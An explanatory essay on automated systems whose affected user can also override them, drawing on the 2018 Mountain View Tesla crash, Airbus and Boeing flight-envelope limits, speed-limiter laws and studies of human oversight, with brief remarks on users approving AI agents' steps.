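# When the person affected is also the one who can override the machine

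## The user as both affected party and decision-maker

Automated systems make or carry out decisions about people, and many of them let a human step in. Often that human is someone other than the person affected, such as a caseworker who can reverse the refusal of a benefit or a doctor who can ignore a suggested diagnosis. In other systems, it is the affected person who can step in. A driver can take back the wheel of a car that steers itself, and a patient can pause an insulin pump. The user of an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks for them, can refuse a step before the agent takes it. Designers of such systems have to decide how much power to give the user, and courts, regulators and accident investigators later have to work out whether that power was of any use in practice.

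On 23 March 2018 a man was commuting south on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with his Tesla on Autopilot, the company's set of driver-assistance functions. Autosteer, the function that keeps the car in its lane, steered left into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. About six seconds later the car, traveling at roughly 71 mph, hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who had neither braked nor steered, died of his injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autosteer had also steered left at what appeared to be the same spot on 27 February and 19 March. Both times the driver had overridden it by steering back to the right within two seconds.

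### The basic terms

The affected party is the person who bears the outcome of a particular automated decision. In the Mountain View crash, that was chiefly the driver. His car spun into the next lane, where two other cars hit it, and one of their drivers suffered minor injuries. That driver was also affected, but as a third party, someone exposed to the outcome who has no control over the system.

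A machine protocol is the rule or routine an automated system follows unless someone intervenes. The Tesla's protocol was to steer by the lane markings and the car ahead, and to drive at the 75 mph the driver had set unless it detected a slower car in front. A person overrides the system by replacing, stopping or reversing what it is doing or about to do, as the driver did in the two earlier corrections.

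A human in the loop is a person who can influence or reverse what an automated system does in a particular case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for someone who approves each decision. It calls a person who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong a human on the loop, and a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance a human over the loop. By this scheme, a driver using Autosteer is on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines that position exactly as one in which the process always ends in a decision if left alone, but a human could prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself. The broad sense is more useful here because it covers both approving and correcting, and the same user may do both within an hour.

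### The triangle in "Strange Loops"

*Strange Loops*, a law review article by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), contains an early statement of the idea that the affected person might also be the human in the loop. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues asked whether it matters that a human appears to be in the loop, apart from whether one is. Their model is a triangle with three roles: the automated component, which does the first sorting of cases; the human in the loop, who has some meaningful discretion over particular cases, from moving a file up the queue to reversing the result; and the affected party. Engineers who wrote the code do not count as humans in the loop, since their influence does not reach the individual case.

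Asking separately whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be gives four combinations, which the article names.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity (most traditional court hearings) | Skeuomorphic humanity (a clerk with no power to depart from the rules) |
| No human appears to be in the loop | Faux automation (a "self-driving" delivery robot that remote workers steer) | Full automation (a lottery) |

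A skeuomorph is a design feature that keeps its look or sound after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The clerk in the table is a human skeuomorph. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a visit to a motor vehicle office where the clerk refuses a digital insurance card and says no exceptions are possible. Because a person delivers the refusal, the visitor thinks a good argument might help, but it can't. Faux automation misleads people in the opposite direction. Food-delivery robots at Berkeley appeared to direct themselves while workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds, so a customer with a grievance would probably have blamed the software.

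All of this assumes that the affected party and the human in the loop are different people. The article notes that they may be the same person in systems that "empower—or seem to empower—users to directly override machine protocols". It gives the point a few sentences and one example, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots tried to override the software and failed, before returning to clerks and chatbots. It doesn't explain what follows when one person has both roles.

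The table changes meaning when the person affected is also the decision-maker. In the clerk's case, one person only appears to be in the loop, and that appearance deceives someone else. A passenger pressing a dead stop button fills both roles, because she appears to be in the loop and is herself deceived. The article's nearest concept is the "theater of volition", a design that makes users feel they have more control than they do. The standard example is the placebo button in a lift. Designers have motives for this besides trickery, since people accept a new machine more readily when it seems to work like the old one.

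Other writers describe the same gap where there is no button. *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction* (2022) argues that people using digital devices sometimes feel in control when they are only responding predictably to what is on the screen. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, extends the argument to choices of career and way of life, where a system can offer many options while weakening the person's ability to question how it arrived at them. This claim is much broader than one about buttons and harder to test, but it illustrates why a long list of options is poor evidence of control.

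The Mountain View crash doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells of the "Strange Loops" table. The driver could take control, and the car displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel every time he switched Autopilot on, so the system both appeared to have a human in the loop and had one. But as far as the data show, he was not in the loop during the last six seconds. The NTSB attributed this to distraction, likely from a game on his phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. The table classifies systems, and a user can drift in and out of the loop from minute to minute without changing how the system is classified.

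### What changes when the roles merge

Some of the change is for the better. Users have a stake in the outcome, so a driver needs no training or pay to want to avoid a concrete barrier. Users also have information about their own case that the machine lacks. The Mountain View driver had better information about one stretch of road than his car did. He drove the route several times a week, and on 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

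How much is this worth? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to tell. They hold that a person overseeing a machine can reliably reduce risk only if four things are true:

1. The person has causal power, meaning that some available action would avert the harm.
2. The person has epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do.
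3. The person has self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention and to follow through on a decision.
4. The person has fitting intentions, meaning that he or she wants to reduce the risk.

A hired overseer may lack the motivation to oversee the machine well because of boredom or a conflict of interest. A user who is also the affected party mostly has that motivation already, at least where her own safety is concerned. Being the affected party doesn't give her any more power to change what the machine does, and it only partly helps her understand the situation, since a driver may know the road well without knowing why the car is turning.

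Even the user's intentions are less reliable than they seem. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, such as that of a recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness. Users also have a conflict, because they switched the system on to get something done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* about AI agents that stop to ask for permission. Such requests blur the line between user and overseer, because the same person is trying to finish a task and is supposed to vet each step towards it. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely.

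When a doctor uses software to assess a patient, the doctor can catch the software's mistake, and a patient who notices something odd can tell the doctor. A user who is also the person affected has no second person to notice what they miss. Ji complains that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system and neglects the person subject to the judgment. That complaint loses some of its force when the two are the same person, but a single lapse of attention then removes both checks. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues find that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it.

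Being able to override the machine can also shift blame toward the person it harms. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Mountain View crash was Autopilot steering the car into the wedge because of its limitations, together with the driver's failure to respond. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also found that he would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked eleven days earlier. The agency does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of suits for damages. Still, the official account of his death includes his own failure to act as a cause, which would rarely happen to a patient who failed to correct her doctor's software.

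Whether that is fair depends on what the person could have done. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if he or she has causal power, knowledge and self-control, the first three items on their list. On this account, a user whose stop button doesn't work is not responsible for failing to stop the machine. Because more than one party can meet the conditions, a user whose button works may share responsibility with the company that built the machine. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their definition as a statement of law.

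### Consent, opting out and appeal

Companies and regulators offer people several other kinds of say over automated systems, which are easy to mistake for an override.

Users give consent before the system acts. A Tesla driver who wanted to use Autosteer first had to confirm that choice on a screen that labeled it "Beta", meaning unfinished, and displayed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel. Confirming gave him no extra power at the moment the car turned. Opting out means not using the system at all. After 19 March, the driver could have steered through that interchange by hand every morning, which would have protected him there but left him without Autosteer's help.

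An appeal comes after the decision, and someone else usually rules on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that laws restricting fully automated decisions commonly give people a right to ask for a human to review a decision after it has been made and consider changing it. That can work for a loan, because the bank can still lend next month, but it is no use in a car. Recourse is a related idea. In the research Ji reviews, it means telling people what they could change about their own circumstances to get a better result from the system, while the protocol stays the same.

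Consent, opting out, complaint and override can exist side by side. For example, a household might join a scheme that lets the electricity company adjust its thermostat when demand is high. It consents by signing up and can opt out by leaving the scheme. If the adjustment makes the house sweltering one afternoon, the household can complain the week after, but it overrides the adjustment only if it turns the thermostat back during that afternoon.

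### How far the roles coincide

The overlap between user and affected party is a matter of degree, and in most of the familiar cases somebody else is exposed too.

| User | What the machine does | What the user can do | Who else bears the outcome | Overlap of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Controls part or all of the flight | Fly manually, switch functions off | Passengers, crew, people on the ground | Partial: the pilot shares the danger, but most people in danger have no control |
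| Driver of a car that steers itself | Steers, brakes, holds speed | Steer, brake, switch it off | Passengers and other road users | Large when alone in the car, never total on a public road |
| Driverless-taxi rider | Does all the driving | Usually ask the car to stop, or call for help | Other road users | Small: fully exposed, barely in control |
| Insulin-pump user | Adjusts insulin to glucose readings | Pause it, change a dose, disconnect | Seldom anyone directly | Almost complete, unless a parent or carer holds the controls |
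| Household with a remotely controlled thermostat | Changes the temperature at times of high demand | Turn it back, if the scheme allows | Others in the home, other customers on the grid | Large for whoever is at the dial, smaller for the rest of the home |
| User of a recommended feed | Chooses and orders what appears | Skip, hide, change settings | People whose posts the feed promotes or buries | Large for what the user sees, though the effect of each control is hard to observe |
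| Owner of an AI agent | Edits files, sends messages, spends money | Approve, refuse, stop | Anyone whose data, money or systems the agent touches | Partial, and different for every task |

The insulin pump is the clearest case of the user being both affected party and decision-maker. The taxi rider is at the other end, close to an ordinary affected party who happens to have a button. Pilots and agent owners are both marked "partial" in the last column, but the people around them are in quite different positions. A pilot who saves himself usually saves the passengers, because they are in the same aircraft. An agent's owner may approve a step that does her no harm but publishes someone else's private data, and her own stake does not protect that person.

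### Five conditions of a real override

A control is a real override if the user knows about it, the user can use it in time, using it changes the outcome, the machine does not undo the change, and the user can bear the consequences. If it fails any of these conditions, it is only an apparent override, even if the button is prominent. This working checklist draws on the sources discussed here, but none of them states it in this form, and it has no legal standing.

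Knowledge comes first because the other conditions have no effect without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a principle of oversight that humans should know they may override the machine. Sterz and colleagues say the person should also know which means of intervention exist and what each would do.

A user may be unable to override the machine because the warning leaves too few seconds to understand what is happening, or because the control works so briefly that even someone who understands the situation cannot reach it in time.

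In discussing effectiveness, Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option". Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where human interventions are ignored by default. European data-protection guidance includes a similar question about whether the human has real authority to change a decision.

The condition that the override should last has the least support in this literature, although it follows from the idea of causal power, because a correction that the machine reverses a moment later prevents nothing. The definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* helps determine how long an override must last by separating overriding a decision from overriding the process that produces it. The Mountain View driver overrode two decisions, and each correction held for the rest of that manoeuvre, which is all the checklist requires. The process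 itself did not change, and it went on to make a third decision.

The checklist is stricter than its main source about the burden that overriding may place on the user. Sterz and colleagues treat an unattractive option as a real one, and they are right that a stop button still works when pressing it would halt a whole production line. But people avoid using controls when doing so hurts them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding should not harm an employee's career. Users face other burdens, such as a cold house, a missed appointment or an hour of doing the agent's work by hand. How much of this is bearable is a judgment that will differ between a feed and an insulin pump.

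The Mountain View driver's control meets four of the five conditions without much argument. He knew of it, it worked, it held, and it took only a turn of the wrist. Whether he had enough time is harder to judge. He had about six seconds and had previously needed two, but the car gave no alert as it left the lane, and he seems to have been looking at his phone. Sterz and colleagues say that human oversight of self-driving fleets is ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. If that holds for a paid supervisor, it should also hold for a commuter, and the driver may have had much less than six seconds in which he could realistically have reacted.

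## Deciding whether to give the user an override, and how strong to make it

The five conditions help determine whether an override works, but a working override can still be a bad idea. A driver who can switch off a speed limiter instantly, and for the whole journey, has a real override even when he is doing 100 mph past a school. Whoever designs the limiter has to decide whether he should have it. Four questions help, and they work best in this order:

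1. Who bears the harm if the user overrides the machine by mistake?
2. Who knows more at the moment of action, the user or the machine?
3. Might the user be impaired at that moment?
4. Did the user ask in advance to be bound?

The first consideration is who would be hurt by a mistake, because that determines who has the burden of proof. The designer needs a good reason to withhold the override if a mistake would hurt only the user, but the user needs a good reason to have it if a mistake would hurt other people.

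Whether the driver or the device has better information can change from one street to the next. Staff at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tried a device that stops a car from accelerating past the limit on its digital map. In IIHS's *With the right mindset, speed limiting technology can be liberating*, the tester found the map mostly accurate, but a colleague lived where it was often wrong. The colleague knew the right limit, so he pressed a temporary override button and sped up. The device has better information when its map is right and the driver hasn't glanced at the speedometer for a while.

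Impairment can cancel whatever advantage the user had. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* points out that a speed limiter can slow a car whose driver is having a seizure. Low blood sugar causes confusion, so an insulin-pump user may be least able to judge a dose just when a wrong one would do the most damage. One solution is an override that works in only one direction. The pump could let a confused user stop the insulin but not add more, because stopping is usually the safer mistake for an hour or two, though not for a whole night.

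A request to be bound comes last because few users make one, and because it raises the hardest problem of the four.

### The case for letting users decide

The classic argument for giving the user the last word is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He thought people usually know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. He also thought judgment, like a muscle, weakens without use, so we lose something when others choose for us, even if they choose well.

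An insulin-pump user may want her glucose to run a little high during an exam because she is afraid of a sudden low. The pump's target may be better for her long-term health, but she bears the risk, so on Mill's principle the decision is hers. A speeding driver can't use the same argument, because speeding endangers other people. According to *Intelligent Speed Assistance* (2026), a guide from GHSA, the association of US state road-safety offices, a pedestrian has about a 10% chance of dying when hit at 23 mph and about a 50% chance at 40 mph. Mill's principle therefore permits a limiter, although it doesn't show that a limiter would do more good than harm.

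Who imposes the limit also matters. A company that sells a pump with a fixed maximum dose does not force patients to accept that limit if they can buy a different pump. A patient whose insurer pays for only one model has less choice, and a driver under a court order has almost none.

An override also does little for autonomy if the user can't tell when to use it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgments, and authenticity, acting on one's own values. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist can see when a patient breathes during an MRI scan and pause the scan. Many AI systems give users no comparable sign of failure, and can be wrong while reporting high confidence. Users then rely on the system too much or too little. The paper proposes giving people better information about when the system may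 fail, which would make an override more useful without making it stronger.

### The paternalist reply

Mill allowed an exception for someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later called this kind of interference soft paternalism, since it overrules only choices that are not fully informed or voluntary.

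Soft paternalism settles some cases that involve no third party. If an insulin pump's sensor shows dangerously low glucose and the user asks for a large extra dose, she has probably misread something or become confused, and the pump should refuse. The exam case is different because the user understands the risk and accepts it.

Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people often choose bad ways of reaching their own goals, and that forcing them to choose better ones can be right when the benefit is large and the burden small. The exam-taker presumably wants to keep her eyesight at sixty, and high glucose threatens it. But a pump company has to guess which of her goals comes first, and it has interests of its own, such as avoiding lawsuits over low glucose.

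Another objection is that restricting the override can make users less competent, which then seems to justify the restriction. A user who never makes a decision may become bad at making it. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI.

In the speeding case, the paternalist argument is mostly unnecessary because the danger to pedestrians is enough justification on its own. The argument matters only for a driver alone on an empty road, and no existing device can certify that a road is empty.

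### Asking to be bound

In a Ulysses contract, a person arranges in advance for others to disregard a later change of mind. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with recurring mental illness sign such a contract while well, asking for treatment even if they refuse it during the next episode, and Dutch law recognises these statements. Gambling self-exclusion is a more common version. GAMSTOP, the British scheme for online gambling, blocks people from licensed sites for a period they choose, between six months and five years, and won't lift the block early.

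Respecting her choice doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides are the same person. The earlier self's decision deserves weight because she made it calmly, knew from experience what would happen, and predicted the request she is now making. But the later self has to live with the restriction and may know something new, such as that she has recovered or that the treatment has side effects she didn't expect. Mill denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery, because that would use freedom to give up freedom. A ban that ends after six months is far less severe than slavery, but his objection applies more strongly the longer a restriction lasts and the fewer ways out it has.

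A craving that a gambling site has worked to produce does seem less one's own than a considered plan, but someone who has relapsed can say exactly the same words as someone who has honestly changed her mind. Designers can avoid having to judge which is which by making restrictions take effect at once and making their removal slow. Under British rules on gambling deposit limits, for example, a customer can lower her limit immediately but has to wait at least 24 hours and confirm before a higher one applies.

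When only the user is at risk, as is roughly true of a gambler with no dependants, no one else's interests can settle the conflict between what he wanted earlier and what he wants now. Other people's interests usually do settle it if they are affected too. If a driver sets a speed limiter and later wants to speed, pedestrians' interests favour keeping the limit. Other people's interests can also favour an override, for example if he is driving a badly injured passenger to hospital.

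A person must have asked to be bound before a system withholds an override to protect them from their own choices. On a hot day in 2022, Colorado households in a power company's energy-saving scheme found their thermostats locked. They had signed up for a discount, so their enrolment was not a request for that kind of protection.

### How often users must be right

These arguments show which way to lean but not how far. A simple calculation helps. Let B be the benefit of a justified override, one where the machine was wrong and the user right, and C the cost of a mistaken one. Let p be the share of overrides that are justified. On average, an override then gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It helps on balance only if

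p × B > (1 − p) × C,

and rearranging gives

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that B is 10 and C is 30. All numbers in this calculation are illustrative. The threshold is 30/40, or 75%, so users must be right three times for every mistake to break even. C includes any harm that a mistake does to other people.

| Illustrative case | B | C | Share that must be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user is affected | 10 | 30 | 75% |
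| A mistake also does 30 of harm to others | 10 | 60 | About 86% |
| A mistake also does 90 of harm to others | 10 | 120 | About 92% |
| Ten people share both the benefit and the cost equally | 100 | 300 | 75% |

The threshold rises when C is large relative to B, and the last row shows that exposing more people doesn't by itself change it. A pilot's override saves everyone on board if he is right and endangers them all if he is wrong, so B and C grow together. A driver who is right to speed usually saves only some time, while pedestrians bear much of the harm if he is wrong, so the threshold for him is higher.

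The formula leaves out the value of deciding for oneself, which Mill cared about most. One could add a fixed amount V to every override, right or wrong, which would change the threshold to (C − V)/(B + C). With V at 6, the threshold falls from 75% to 60% when only the user is affected, and from 86% to 77% when a mistake also does 30 units of harm to others. A follower of Mill would reject adding V in the exam-taker's case, because under his principle nobody else may decide how much her choice is worth.

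The formula also relies on averages, which hide the rare mistake that kills someone. It counts harm to a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk, the same as harm to the driver, who did. Using it requires someone to judge afterwards which overrides were justified, which means knowing what the machine would have done. The value of p is also rarely the same across a whole product. Drivers may nearly always be right to override a limiter when the map is wrong and nearly always wrong to do so late at night, which is a reason to vary the override's strength by situation.

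### Grades of strength

A designer can give the user a full override, a partial one, or none, and each option changes a different part of the calculation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks the machine's actions by assertiveness. At the mild end, the machine only displays information. At higher levels, it highlights, recommends, or interrupts until the user acknowledges something. A hard stop blocks the user's work until some criterion is met, and in a takeover the machine acts without the user's input.

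A full override lets the user switch the function off. It suits cases where users are already right often enough, or where only they are at risk.

With a soft limit, the user can override the machine by pushing harder. The hope is that people with a good reason will push and people who have drifted over by accident won't. A soft limit is worth having only if the extra force deters a larger share of mistaken attempts than of justified ones. Suppose users attempt 100 overrides, 60 justified and 40 mistaken, and each justified one does 10 units of good (B) while each mistaken one does 30 units of harm (C). If all of them succeed, they do 600 units of good and 1,200 of harm. If the extra force deters 30 of the mistaken attempts but only 6 of the justified ones, the rest do 540 units of good and 300 of harm, and the override is now worth having. If it deters half of each, 60% of the remaining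 attempts are still justified, so the override still does more harm than good.

A delay or a confirmation step also filters override attempts, but it takes time. The delay hardly matters to a gambler raising a deposit limit. In a car, it might halve the benefit of a justified override to 5, which raises the threshold to about 86%.

A temporary override mainly reduces the harm from a mistake. If the machine takes back control after a few seconds and that cuts C from 30 to 10, users need to be right only half the time. But some good reasons for overriding the machine last longer than the override.

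A hard limit blocks justified overrides as well as mistaken ones. It makes sense when even the best filter would let through too many mistakes, and it blocks the fewest justified overrides when it lies far outside anything a sensible user would try.

Jalaeian and colleagues would object to that last grade. They hold that because users are responsible for what the system does, they must be able to take full control of it. They cite the two 737 MAX crashes, in which the pilots could not take full control and 346 people died. The principle is appealing where the user answers for the result and can judge the situation, but much less so for a drunk driver, who is also responsible but whose judgment is impaired.

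### Airbus and Boeing

The best-known disagreement over hard and soft limits is in airliner design. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers relay the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. They can also keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely. Airbus built hard limits into the A320, which entered service in 1988, while Boeing built soft ones into the 777, which followed in 1995.

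| | Airbus A320 with all systems normal | Boeing 777 with all systems normal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank (tilt to one side) | Never more than 67°. Past 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33° when the pilot releases the stick | Past about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push through |
| Pitch | At most 30° nose up and 15° nose down, with less nose-up allowed at low speed | No hard limit |
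| Load | +2.5 g to −1 g, or +2 g to 0 g with flaps out | No hard limit |
| Flying too slowly | Full back stick gives the steepest safe angle to the airflow and no more | The control column gets heavier and shakes, but the pilot can still pull into a stall |
| Flying too fast | The computers raise the nose | The column resists going faster, but the pilot can insist |

A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Airbus's case is clearest when a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead. She can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will deliver the steepest climb the wing can manage without stalling. A Boeing pilot has to find that limit by feel and hold the plane there, under stress and with only seconds to act.

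Boeing argues that no designer can foresee every emergency, so the pilot should be able to use everything the aircraft has. Airliners have reserves of strength beyond 2.5 g. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet off California. The crew put roughly 5 g on the aircraft during the recovery, and it landed badly damaged with everyone alive. A hard 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery. Airbus's defenders answer that its bank limit would have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive at all, and both arguments may be right.

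Hard limits also depend on sensors. On 7 October 2008, a unit on a Qantas A330 fed the flight computers false readings of the wing's angle to the air. The computers reacted as if the plane was about to stall and twice pitched the nose down over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. The captain pulled back straight away and told investigators that at first the stick seemed to do nothing. In 2014, a Lufthansa A321 lost about 4,000 feet after two of its angle sensors froze. The European regulator then instructed crews in that situation to switch off two of the three air-data units, which takes the aircraft out of its normal mode and gives pilots back full authority. Crews can therefore get around even Airbus's hard limits, if they know the procedure and have time to use it.

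Accident rates can't show which maker's approach is safer, because the two fleets also differ in age, routes and pilot training. But Airbus set its limits far outside normal flight, which explains much of why pilots accept them. Airliners rarely bank more than 30°, so a limit of 67° almost never blocks a justified manoeuvre. A car limiter set at the posted speed limit, by contrast, interferes with ordinary driving every day.

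### Speed limiters for everyone

The European Union may have chosen a soft limit for that reason, and its rules at least have that effect. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) reads the speed limit from signs or maps and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The EU has required it in new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2021). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) contains the technical details.

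Carmakers can choose how the car responds to speeding. The European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* explains that some systems only warn the driver, with a light and then a sound or vibration. Others push the accelerator pedal gently back against the driver's foot or reduce the speed themselves, and the driver can override either of these by pressing the pedal a little harder. The European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* adds that the law requires every type to be overridable and that the driver can switch the system off for the current journey.

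The system comes back on each time the car starts, so a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off every time, a small delay repeated for the life of the car. The European Commission describes the driver as "always in full control of the driving speed", which is accurate because the rules add effort but leave the choice to the driver.

American drivers seem to want a similar margin. GHSA's guide cites an IIHS survey in which about half of drivers found a limiter that intervenes acceptable, but only a third did if it intervened at 1 or 2 mph over the limit. One of the guide's authors tried a limiter on his own pickup. When it was set at 2 mph over, he constantly checked the speedometer, which is itself a hazard. He was happy with 5 mph over on local roads and 10 on interstates. A coalition of limiter companies partly funded the guide, which makes its praise for limiters somewhat less credible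 and its complaints about them more so.

### Speed limiters for repeat speeders

US states have started to fit much harder limits to the cars of drivers with bad records. Boleman (2026) reports in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* that Virginia was the first state with a statewide court-ordered programme. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB 2096* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2026. It lets courts order a limiter for 60 days to six months instead of suspending the licence of someone convicted of reckless driving by speed. If the driver was doing more than 100 mph, the court must order one or the other. Tampering with the device is a crime.

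The Virginia act has no clause giving drivers an override. It requires the state to certify devices that don't impede safe driving, and the magazine Governing reports that drivers can exceed the limit briefly, for instance to merge onto a freeway. The act therefore leaves the override, an important safety feature, to regulations and manufacturers.

Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025) requires every speed-limiting device to let the car exceed the speed limit on up to three occasions a month, once the programme starts in 2029. The override clause sets no maximum length for an occasion, but it refers to an existing traffic rule that lets drivers exceed the limit on a two-lane road for as long as it takes to pass a slower vehicle. Arizona instead sets the speed and duration of the override. From July 2027 its limiters must allow up to 10 mph over the limit for 60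 seconds, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*

Critics of limiters worry about emergencies such as rushing to the hospital, passing a slow truck or escaping danger. GHSA replies that drivers have no legal right to speed and that a button can suspend the device for a short time. The claim about legal rights is too sweeping, as the Washington passing rule shows, and whether a button is enough depends on its design. New York City's fleet trial gave drivers 15 seconds, which helps someone pass a truck but is almost useless for reaching a hospital. Washington's overrides have no time limit, so they would cover the drive to the hospital, but drivers get only three a month, whatever the reason. A driver who has used all three to get to work on time couldn't use another that month to take a bleeding passenger to the hospital.

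These drivers should get a harder limit than Europeans do because their records suggest that their decisions to speed are justified less often, and other people bear much of the harm when they aren't. The alternative, suspending their licences, is also worse for them. Land Line's *States turn to tech to slow down speed addicts* (2026) reports that Representative Quang Nguyen, who sponsored the Arizona law, told a hearing that the state was already taking away the right to drive and that he only wanted people to get to work. Suspension also protects the public less than it appears to, since the Washington legislature cites an estimate that more than 70% of people with suspended licences keep driving.

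Some of these programmes look like self-binding, but a person who accepts a limiter to avoid something worse is bargaining, and hasn't necessarily decided that his later self needs restraining. A Virginia driver with too many penalty points can choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with a limiter. Defendants may also have one fitted before trial, and a defence lawyer told Boleman that he would advise clients who speed to do so. The IIHS tester, who chose when the device would cut in and wasn't facing court, came closer to self-binding.

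The Washington act also makes a driver with a limiter "exclusively responsible" for driving safely and lawfully. That seems fair for speeding, since the device never makes the car go faster. It is harder to defend if a driver cannot accelerate out of danger because the map is wrong and the driver has used all three overrides.

### What restriction does to the sense of responsibility

If people feel less responsible when a machine narrows their choices, a safer design may also produce a less careful user. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do feel less responsible. In the study, 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as a failed camera or bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out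 actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. Each participant had the same number available in every flight. In the tenth flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups, and the difference across the four groups was large (H = 98.87, p < .001 on a test that compares ranked scores). They also felt they had less of a causal role in the crash and less understanding of it. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from each other. The groups rated the developer's responsibility about equally.

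Accuracy over the first nine flights followed the same pattern. People with one action made better and faster decisions, while cutting the number of actions from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. Safety improved only in the group that felt less responsible. That improvement was built into the design, because the one action left was always correct, which real systems can't guarantee.

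Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the user's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody in the study was aboard the drone. People in danger have a reason to pay attention whether or not they feel responsible, so a weaker sense of responsibility probably matters less for an insulin-pump user than for a driver, whose sense of responsibility also protects pedestrians.

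No available action could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight. Sterz and colleagues hold that responsibility requires the power to prevent the harm, so on their account no participant was responsible for the crash. Those who had several buttons felt responsible anyway. If users react the same way outside the laboratory, an apparent override can make people blame themselves for harm they could not have stopped.

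## Finding out whether users' overrides make outcomes better

Whether an override is worth offering depends partly on how often users are right to use it. A designer needs to know how often users override the machine, how many of those overrides are justified, and how often users fail to step in when they should. The machine can easily log the first number, but that number is of little use without the other two, which take far more work to collect.

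As an illustration, suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions for each of two groups of users and gets 60 wrong in each group. Each group overrides the system 60 times, and every justified override fixes the error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong, user overrides | 50 | 15 |
| Machine right, user overrides | 10 | 45 |
| Machine wrong, user does nothing | 10 | 45 |
| Bad outcomes in total | 20 | 90 |

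Both groups have an override rate of 6%. Without overrides, each would have had 60 bad outcomes. Group A's overrides reduce that to 20, while group B's raise it to 90. About 83% of group A's overrides are justified, compared with 25% of group B's. The threshold formula gives the share that must be justified for overrides to improve outcomes, which depends on how serious a mistake is.

Published figures often show how many people override a machine, or how often, but not whether the overrides helped. FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports that 12.8% of drivers surveyed in several countries actively switch off adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. Some may have had a car that braked for no reason, and others may like to drive closer to the car in front. In New York, drivers of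 50 city vehicles with speed limiters disabled the cap hundreds of times in four months, according to Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). The city's announcement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2023), said officials still had to determine what had prompted the overrides. Approval rates for AI agents have the same weakness, since they count careful and careless approvals alike.

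A low rate is no easier to read. The machine may rarely be wrong, or users may not know that the button exists.

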